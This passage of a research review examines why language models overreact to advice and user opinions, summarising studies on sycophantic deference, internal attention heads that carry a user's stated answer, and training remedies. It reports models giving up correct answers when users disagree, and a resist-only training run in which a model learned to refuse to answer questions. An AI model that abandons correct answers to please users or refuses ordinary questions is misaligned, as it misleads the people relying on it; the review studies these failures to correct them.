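Gemma can't have ignored its prior completely. If it had, it would have lost 20 points of confidence when the adviser agreed with it, but it gained confidence. Its initial confidence also predicted whether it would switch answers.

A partly discounted prior is harder to rule out. If Gemma gave the advice its proper weight, it would have to give its prior a weight of at least 0.61, or supporting advice would lower a confidence of 0.90. If it gave the advice double weight, a prior weight of 0.23 would be enough. A heavily discounted prior therefore fits the response to support only if Gemma also overweights advice, as in the earlier calculation that came close to both of its ratios.

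A direct test would put the facts in the prompt as well and check whether the overreaction shrinks. Kumaran and colleagues put them there in their experiment with invented cities, but used the experiment only to test choice-supportive bias. Gemma changed about a third of its hidden answers, as it did for real cities. These averages combine opposing, supporting and neutral advice, so more changes after neutral advice could have masked a weaker response to opposing advice. If that didn't happen, opposing advice was about as persuasive when the facts were in the prompt as when they weren't, which counts against this explanation.

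### How a stated opinion displaces a known answer

Researchers have also looked inside models to find out when an outside opinion starts to determine the answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers for every token. The list after the last layer determines the next token. Researchers can decode the list after an earlier layer to see which answer the model favours at that point.

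In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, along with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. When the prompt didn't include the user's opinion, the right answer pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19. When it did, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer took over by about layer 19.

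The researchers then copied Llama's internal activity at layer 32 from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, and Llama agreed with the user much less often. But layer 32 is Llama's last, so copying the activity there largely copies the answer too, and the test can't show where in the model the answer was determined.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after a user named a wrong option. They copied the model's activity, one layer at a time, from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the right answer at around layer 12.

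For comparison, they swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct letter without stating any opinion. Copying activity at layers before 17 then had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to start retrieving its answer at layer 17, several layers after the opinion has reached the place where the answer will form.

In Llama, a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry most of the information about the user's opinion. When the researchers replaced the output of four heads with their output from the run without an opinion, the share of these questions on which Llama followed the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. The heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user named instead of the answer itself. Copying their output into an unrelated question had little effect, because the pointer had nothing to refer to there.

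This sequence could explain why a model would discount its prior only when someone names an answer. The opinion arrives before the model has retrieved its own answer and influences what it retrieves, so the model may never form the full belief it should weigh against the advice. Neutral advice names no answer, so it would not affect retrieval, which fits Gemma's nearly correct average confidence in that condition.

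But both studies used only wrong opinions, so they can't show whether models react more strongly to opposition than to support. Chen and colleagues also traced only the questions on which a model gave way. Llama gave way to at least one of three wrong opinions on 32.8% of the questions it could answer correctly.

The process may also differ in Gemma 3 12B. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the representations of excessive agreement about facts and about opinions were more unified in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

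### Does it matter who names the answer?

Gemma's response to the 50% adviser suggests that a named answer has some influence even if its source knows nothing. Wang and colleagues found something similar when users described their own expertise. In the four models trained to follow instructions, agreement varied by less than five percentage points between users who called themselves beginners, intermediates or experts. The three kinds of prompt also produced overlapping patterns of internal activity, and Wang and colleagues concluded that models do not represent expertise.

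Their results for third-person opinions suggest otherwise. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong opinion:

| Model | Beginner, "I believe" | Expert, "I believe" | Beginner, "they believe" | Expert, "they believe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
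| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

When the opinion belonged to a third person, the models agreed with experts 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners. They can evidently take some account of competence, but they did not when the user was the source. The adviser in the latitude experiment was also a third party, and Gemma responded to its stated accuracy. Models may therefore respond separately to a named answer and to its source, as in the regression proposed earlier.

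### Training on human feedback may reward deference

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the models may learn to defer. If this causes the overreaction, it should be weaker in models without this training. Kumaran and colleagues suggest running their experiment on such models but did not do so.

Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. Seven of the ten attention heads that most strongly carried the opinion were the same in both versions, so this training did not create the mechanism, but it did seem to strengthen it. When the researchers replaced the output of one of the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads, this undid an average of 11.6% of the shift towards the wrong answer, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the original model.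 The heads that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in the two versions.

Part of this difference could come from choosing the ten strongest heads in the tuned model, since those heads are likely to look weaker in any other model. A regression across all the early heads avoids most of this problem and gave a smaller increase, about a third.

These effects are measured as shares of each model's own shift. They show that the opinion heads account for a larger share of the shift after training, but not that the shift is larger or that the tuned model gives in more often. The tuned model also received the wrong answer as a message from a user, while the original model received it as a line of plain text. That difference in format could have affected the result, as could parts of assistant training other than human feedback.

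Wang and colleagues tested seven models, three of which (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) had been trained only to predict text. All three often agreed with the user, but they seem to have known almost none of the answers, so their agreement may not show that deference can arise without human feedback. When users called themselves beginners and these models did not follow them, the models picked the right answer only 30% to 33% of the time, while guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%. Llama was right in 81% of such cases.

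A model that has no information about the answer should follow any source that is more accurate than chance, so the high agreement in these three models doesn't show that they overreacted.

Neither study specified the user's accuracy, so neither shows whether training moves a model's response further from Bayes' rule. The pre-trained models discussed earlier updated too little, which would fit with the overreaction starting in later training. But that study tested the models on remarks and descriptions, not on advice.

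Learning to defer also doesn't explain why opposing advice would have more effect than supporting advice, beyond the asymmetry that appears on the probability scale when a model overreacts equally to both. One possible explanation is that people reward a model for conceding when they correct it, but rarely for becoming more confident when they agree with it. Comparing models before and after training would test this only if the comparison included both kinds of advice.

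### The conversation may imply an error

People seldom go back to question a correct answer. A model could learn from this that an answer someone questions is usually wrong, and lower its confidence before considering the objection itself. If so, the same counterargument should have more effect when presented as an objection to the model's answer than when presented as one of two answers to compare.

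Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this on eight models, using multiple-choice questions from five datasets. They collected answers with reasoning from several models and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another. In one condition, the user presented the conflicting answer in a follow-up message. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one.

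The models accepted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when the answers were shown side by side. Seven of the eight models accepted it more often as a follow-up. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which accepted 37.6% of follow-ups and 46.1% of the same answers shown side by side.

The follow-up increased acceptance whether or not the model's first answer was right. Kim and Khashabi had chosen the pairs so that the first answer was right about half the time. The table gives averages across the eight models, including some calculated from the individual scores:

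| How the conflicting answer arrived | All cases | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal follow-up, with reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal follow-up, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

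Moving the same argument into a follow-up made models abandon right answers 14 points more often and wrong answers 11 points more often, but it did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Choice-supportive bias should have made them more likely to keep their answers, since the follow-up left each answer visible as the model's own turn, but the effect of the challenge seems to have been stronger.

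The follow-up differed from the comparison in other ways too. The conflicting answer was always the last thing the model read, so the model may have given it more weight simply because it was recent. The follow-up also recorded choices instead of confidence, and it did not state how reliable the user was.

Wording had an even larger effect. The formal follow-up without reasoning and the casual "The answer should be C" both name an answer without arguing for it, but models accepted the casual version 60 percentage points more often. It sounds more certain, which may justify some extra weight. The formal version also asked the model to consider its prior analysis, which may have made it more likely to keep its first answer. If so, the result would fit the explanation that models discount their prior as well as the explanation that they take a contradiction to imply an error.

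Models responded somewhat to the quality of the arguments. Kim and Khashabi had another model score the reasoning in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the user's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the models' own when they changed their answers, and 2.58 points lower when they kept them.

### Being asked again and being told you are wrong

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) separates the effect of an objection from that of simply receiving another message. A model acting as a clinician makes a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. A simulated patient then either continues the conversation without objecting or disagrees without suggesting another diagnosis.

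Disagreement was enough to make most of the models give up many of their most confident diagnoses, but a neutral message was not. Most gave up no more than 11.4% after a neutral message, although the rate was 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.5% for Mistral 7B. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, gave up 1.9% after a neutral message and 26.7% after disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 93.5% after disagreement.

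Some of these changes may be reasonable, because patients know things about their symptoms that a clinician does not. The confidence ratings are also a poor measure of the models' priors, because the models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, whatever their internal certainty.

Most models gave up their top-rated diagnoses less often when the patient named another diagnosis than when the patient simply disagreed, so a tendency to adopt suggested answers cannot fully explain the overreaction. An unlikely suggestion may lead the model to give the patient's view less weight, whereas after a simple objection the model can switch to its own second choice.

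Chen and colleagues found a similar distinction inside models. When a user rejected Llama's answer and named another, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for an opinion stated at the start. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four were the same. Several of the other heads carried information about the model's original, correct answer. Replacing their output helped restore that answer, so the researchers infer that these heads suppress it.

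A model may therefore have one process for moving towards a named answer and another for backing away from its own. The second process seems to vary between models. Bare doubt led Llama to abandon 38.6% of the answers it knew, Mistral 10.7% and Gemma 2 9B 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B's resistance may not extend to later Gemma models or to other tasks, since Gemma 3 27B often changed its answer after bare disagreement when acting as a clinician.

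In the latitude experiment, the neutral condition controls for being asked again but not for being told of a disagreement. Being told of a disagreement could therefore contribute to the overreaction when the first answer is visible. It can't explain the overreaction when the first answer is hidden, because no disagreement is visible then.

The hidden-answer prompt might still imply that Gemma had made a mistake. It included another model's answer, followed by a statement that Gemma could change its own. People usually say such things when two answers differ, so Gemma might have treated the advice as a correction. This would pull it towards any answer the adviser named, opposing or supporting, even if the adviser was only 50% accurate.

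### Models may copy human habits

Language models learn from human writing, so they might also learn how people respond to advice. People often give their own judgment more weight than someone else's, as the participants did in the diagnosis experiment by Zhong and colleagues.

If a model applied the participants' weights (1.41 for its own belief and 0.87 for an AI's advice) to a prior of 0.80, opposing advice from a 70% accurate adviser would lower its confidence only to 0.77. Bayes' rule would lower it to 0.63, and Gemma's average ratio would lower it to 0.37. A model that copied these participants would therefore underreact to opposing advice.

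People also seem to respond more to agreement than to disagreement. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for patients described in short texts and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI voice then recommended the same diagnosis or a different one, and they chose and rated their confidence again. Their confidence rose after the AI agreed with them but barely changed after it disagreed.

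The participants' ratings can't be compared directly with Gemma's confidence, which always referred to its first answer. Participants who changed their diagnosis rated their confidence in the new one, so their rating could stay the same even if they had lost much of their confidence in the first. They switched in 45.7% of cases after the AI disagreed and 1.2% after it agreed. The AI's accuracy was unstated, so there is no Bayesian standard for how often they should have switched.

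Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is a closer comparison. Participants wagered according to their confidence and could adjust the wager after seeing a partner's judgment. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. They also considered how strong their partner's opinion was when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed.

Imitating these habits would produce the opposite of Gemma's asymmetry. It could help explain choice-supportive bias, since people also become more confident in an option after choosing it, but something else would have to cause Gemma to give opposing advice too much weight.

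Models might instead copy how people respond to disagreement in writing. An objection to a factual claim often comes with a correction, which the reply may accept. A model trained on such exchanges could learn to concede, even though the people who wrote them were slow to change their private beliefs. This imitation would be hard to distinguish from a model inferring from the objection that its answer was wrong, because both would come from conversations in which people mainly object to wrong answers.

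## Can the updating be corrected?

Taking advice can make a model less accurate. Gemma 3 12B got 75.6% of the latitude questions right by itself. If it always adopted the answer of an adviser who is right 60% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 60%. Under the switching rule, it would change its answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. If that confidence were calibrated, its accuracy would stay at 75.6% or rise.

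For example, suppose a model has a confidence of 0.55 on 40 of every 100 questions and 0.893 on the other 60, which gives an average of 75.6%. It consults a real adviser who is equally accurate on both groups. Its final accuracy would be:

| Adviser's accuracy | Ignoring all advice | Switching rule | Gemma's switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 73.6% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 60.0% |
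| 70% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

A remedy needs testing on good corrections as well as bad ones, because one that only makes the model firmer can look successful. Ignoring all advice beats Gemma's behaviour in every row, but if the adviser were right 90% of the time, it would leave accuracy at 75.6%, while the switching rule would raise it to 90%. A remedy also needs testing on supporting advice, where counting right answers would miss any overconfidence.

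### Hiding the first answer

The simplest change is to delete the model's first answer before asking again. This removes choice-supportive bias, but it also makes the model overreact more to opposing advice, because the bias had partly offset that overreaction. Leaving the answer visible doesn't solve the problem either, since the balance between the two errors differs from model to model.

### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

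Models still made many of the same errors when told to follow Bayes' rule, but an ordinary program can apply the rule for them. The program would ask the model the question without any advice, read its score for each option, and convert the scores into probabilities with a temperature fitted on questions whose answers are known. It would then use Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the adviser's record and return the more probable answer. AutoDiscovery's pooled calculation also performs the final step outside the model.

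For the latitude questions, this program would be the ideal observer that Kumaran and colleagues compared models with. The model would receive neither the advice nor its own earlier answer, so neither could distort its confidence. The program would give supporting and opposing advice equal weight in log-odds. The result would still depend on how well calibrated the model is and how much its mistakes overlap with the adviser's.

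The program also needs to know how accurate the adviser is, and a short record gives only a rough idea. If an adviser got 14 of 20 earlier questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 48% and 86%, so its advice could justify shifting the log-odds by anything from about 0 to 1.8. With 700 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 67% and 73%, or a shift of about 0.7 to 1.0.

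In an ordinary chat there is usually no record of the user's reliability. A company could estimate how often its users object to right and wrong answers, but the average would give some users too much weight and others too little. Asking the model to estimate each user's reliability would mean relying again on the judgment that the program was meant to replace. An objection may also contain a new argument, whose strength does not depend only on who makes it.

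### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Even when nobody can write down the full calculation, a model might learn to approximate it from examples. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a flight recommendation task. A simulated traveller has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted.

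There are 624 possible sets of preferences. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each choice. The researchers trained three models to imitate its recommendations, using ten conversations for each possible traveller. They trained other copies on an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights after the first and the fifth round:

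| Model | Before training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and the Bayesian Assistant went from 58% to 81%. Its recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds, yet the models learned more from them than from the oracle's right answers. This is probably because the oracle's early recommendations used knowledge that wasn't in the conversation, while the Bayesian Assistant's guesses showed what the evidence supported at each point.

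The training also raised Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on web shopping, where an exact Bayesian calculation would be hard to write. The trained models were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant with real people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined how the trained models reach their recommendations. They found that the Bayesian-trained Gemma chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained version. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

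The researchers then used linear probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity, and calculated the best flight from those estimates instead of using the model's own choice. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and 78% for the oracle-trained one. The Bayesian-trained model was already using most of the information the probes could find, so its remaining errors came mainly from imperfect beliefs, while the oracle-trained model had useful information that it did not use when choosing flights.

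Qiu and colleagues also asked models to rate the traveller's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then computed a recommendation from the ratings outside the model. These recommendations were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave directly. This method works for flights because a few numbers describe each option, but it would be much harder to use for products described in free text.

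The flight task includes both agreement and disagreement, since the traveller either confirms the model's recommendation or corrects it. An ideal reasoner would update only on the traveller's choice, regardless of whether the model had guessed it. The main results combine the two cases, so they do not show whether the trained models learned equally from both.

The simulated travellers are also always right about what they want, so training on their corrections doesn't show a model how to discount an unreliable source. It might not help Gemma respond correctly to an adviser who is right 60% of the time. Training for that would require examples with advisers of varying accuracy and the ideal response to each.

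### Training on good and bad persuasion

Another method trains models to resist wrong arguments and accept right ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some arguing for its answer and others accepting or resisting the other model's argument. The debate then continued separately from each reply.

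The researchers gave each reply a score:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

A right answer scores 3 if two more right answers follow it and the conversation ends there. A reply that only expresses doubt can also score well if it leads to right answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, and balanced the examples so that resisting did not outnumber accepting. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept.

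They tested Llama 3.1 70B in several ways. In one test, another model argued for false answers, and in another, the user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?" A third test used debates in which half the challenges opposed a right answer and half corrected a wrong one:

| Training | Misled by false arguments | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
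|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training to resist worked best against false arguments, but the resulting model accepted few good corrections, which a test of only false arguments would have missed. In some training runs, it also learned to refuse to answer questions, which explains its low accuracy before any challenge. Balanced training improved on the untrained model in every column.

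When challenged, the balanced model still gave up 19.6% of its right answers, while correcting 68.7% of its wrong ones. Under Tang and Lin's break-even rule, challenging a model with these rates raises its accuracy only if it starts below 78%. For the untrained model, the limit is 57%. If the balanced model started at 90% accuracy and these rates stayed the same, challenging every answer would still lower its accuracy.

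The benefit was less clear in a smaller model, Mistral 7B. Balanced training raised the share of right answers it kept from 25.3% to 53.0%, but lowered the share of corrections it accepted from 65.6% to 59.2%. That drop is about as large as the variation between training runs.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a balanced Llama 3.1 8B change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing the two answers is sensible when nothing is known about the speaker, but an ideal observer would also use the speaker's record. The training debates did not include speakers' records, so the model could not learn from them to trust an adviser who is right 90% of the time more than one who is right 60% of the time.

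Both halves of the balanced test involve disagreement. The researchers did not measure how much confidence the models gained when someone agreed with them, so the models could still overreact to support after balanced training.

### Rewarding consistent probabilities

Atwell and colleagues tested remedies that compare a model with its own stated probabilities. One of them corrects the prior. On questions with known outcomes, they fitted a curve that converts each stated prior into the frequency with which such predictions came true. They then adjusted the posterior to match:

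corrected posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (corrected prior odds / stated prior odds)

If a model's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the corrected prior is 0.70, the corrected posterior is 0.84. Correcting both the prior and the posterior reduced the average squared distance between the models' posteriors and the ones Bayes' rule required, while correcting only the prior increased it.

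This correction can make a model's final belief more accurate, but it does not change how strongly the model updates. A model that gives opposing advice double weight will still do so afterwards. The correction shifts the prior, the stated posterior and the required posterior by the same amount in log-odds, so the error in log-odds stays the same. The error in percentage points shrinks only when the shift moves the posteriors closer to 0 or 1, where the same log-odds gap covers fewer points. As expected, the measured pull of a user's opinion hardly changed.

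The other remedies train the model. In BayesSFT, the researchers selected 600 cases in which a model's posterior was already close to the one its own probabilities required. They trained it to give that same posterior whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third person's opinion or the user's. In BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of possible posteriors and trained it to prefer the one closer to the required value. They tried both methods only on Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model in their main comparison. The table shows how far opinions shifted its log-odds, with the last column based on five sampled estimates for each question instead of one:

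| Training | Third person's opinion | Extra shift for the user | Total shift | Total shift, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 0.505 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 | 0.344 |

Both methods brought the model's posteriors significantly closer to the required ones. BayesSFT also removed most of the user's extra influence, but largely by making the model respond more to third persons. It increased the total pull of an opinion from 0.505 to 0.774 in the five-sample measurements. BayesDPO reduced it in both measurements.

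The training target is also questionable, because it treats every opinion as worthless. If a user is right 70% of the time, their opinion should shift the log-odds by 0.847. A model that fully met the target would give the same posterior with and without an opinion, and so would ignore even a well-informed user. The tests do not detect this problem, because they include no information about how accurate anyone is. They also do not separate opinions that agree with the model's initial leaning from those that oppose it.

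### Treating chosen and rejected options alike

The remaining remedy targets choice-supportive bias in its older sense, the tendency to view an option more favorably after choosing it. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes a way to generate training examples in which a feature's quality does not depend on whether the model chose the option that has it.

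In 2,000 of the examples, a model evaluates features of both chosen and rejected options. Paired questions differ in which option was chosen. In another 500, the model judges options, or matches features to them, using only the facts provided. The researchers trained GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on these examples. They then repeated the memory and evaluation tests that Zhuang and colleagues had used to detect the bias.

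The bias fell by an average of 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in the evaluation test. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the scores for chosen and rejected options shrank from 4.30 points to 0.23. Both kinds of example were necessary, because training on the 2,000 paired examples alone increased the memory bias by about 20% on average.

A smaller gap does not always mean better answers. After training, GPT-4o-mini correctly matched more of the positive features for rejected options (53%, up from 34%) but fewer for chosen ones (47%, down from 66%).

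In these tests, the model receives no advice after it chooses, so they don't measure how it responds to support or opposition. The training might also reduce the extra confidence a model gains from seeing its own answer, but the experiments did not test that. If the training reduced that confidence without changing how the model responds to advice, the model would give way to opposing advice more often, which is also the drawback of hiding the answer.
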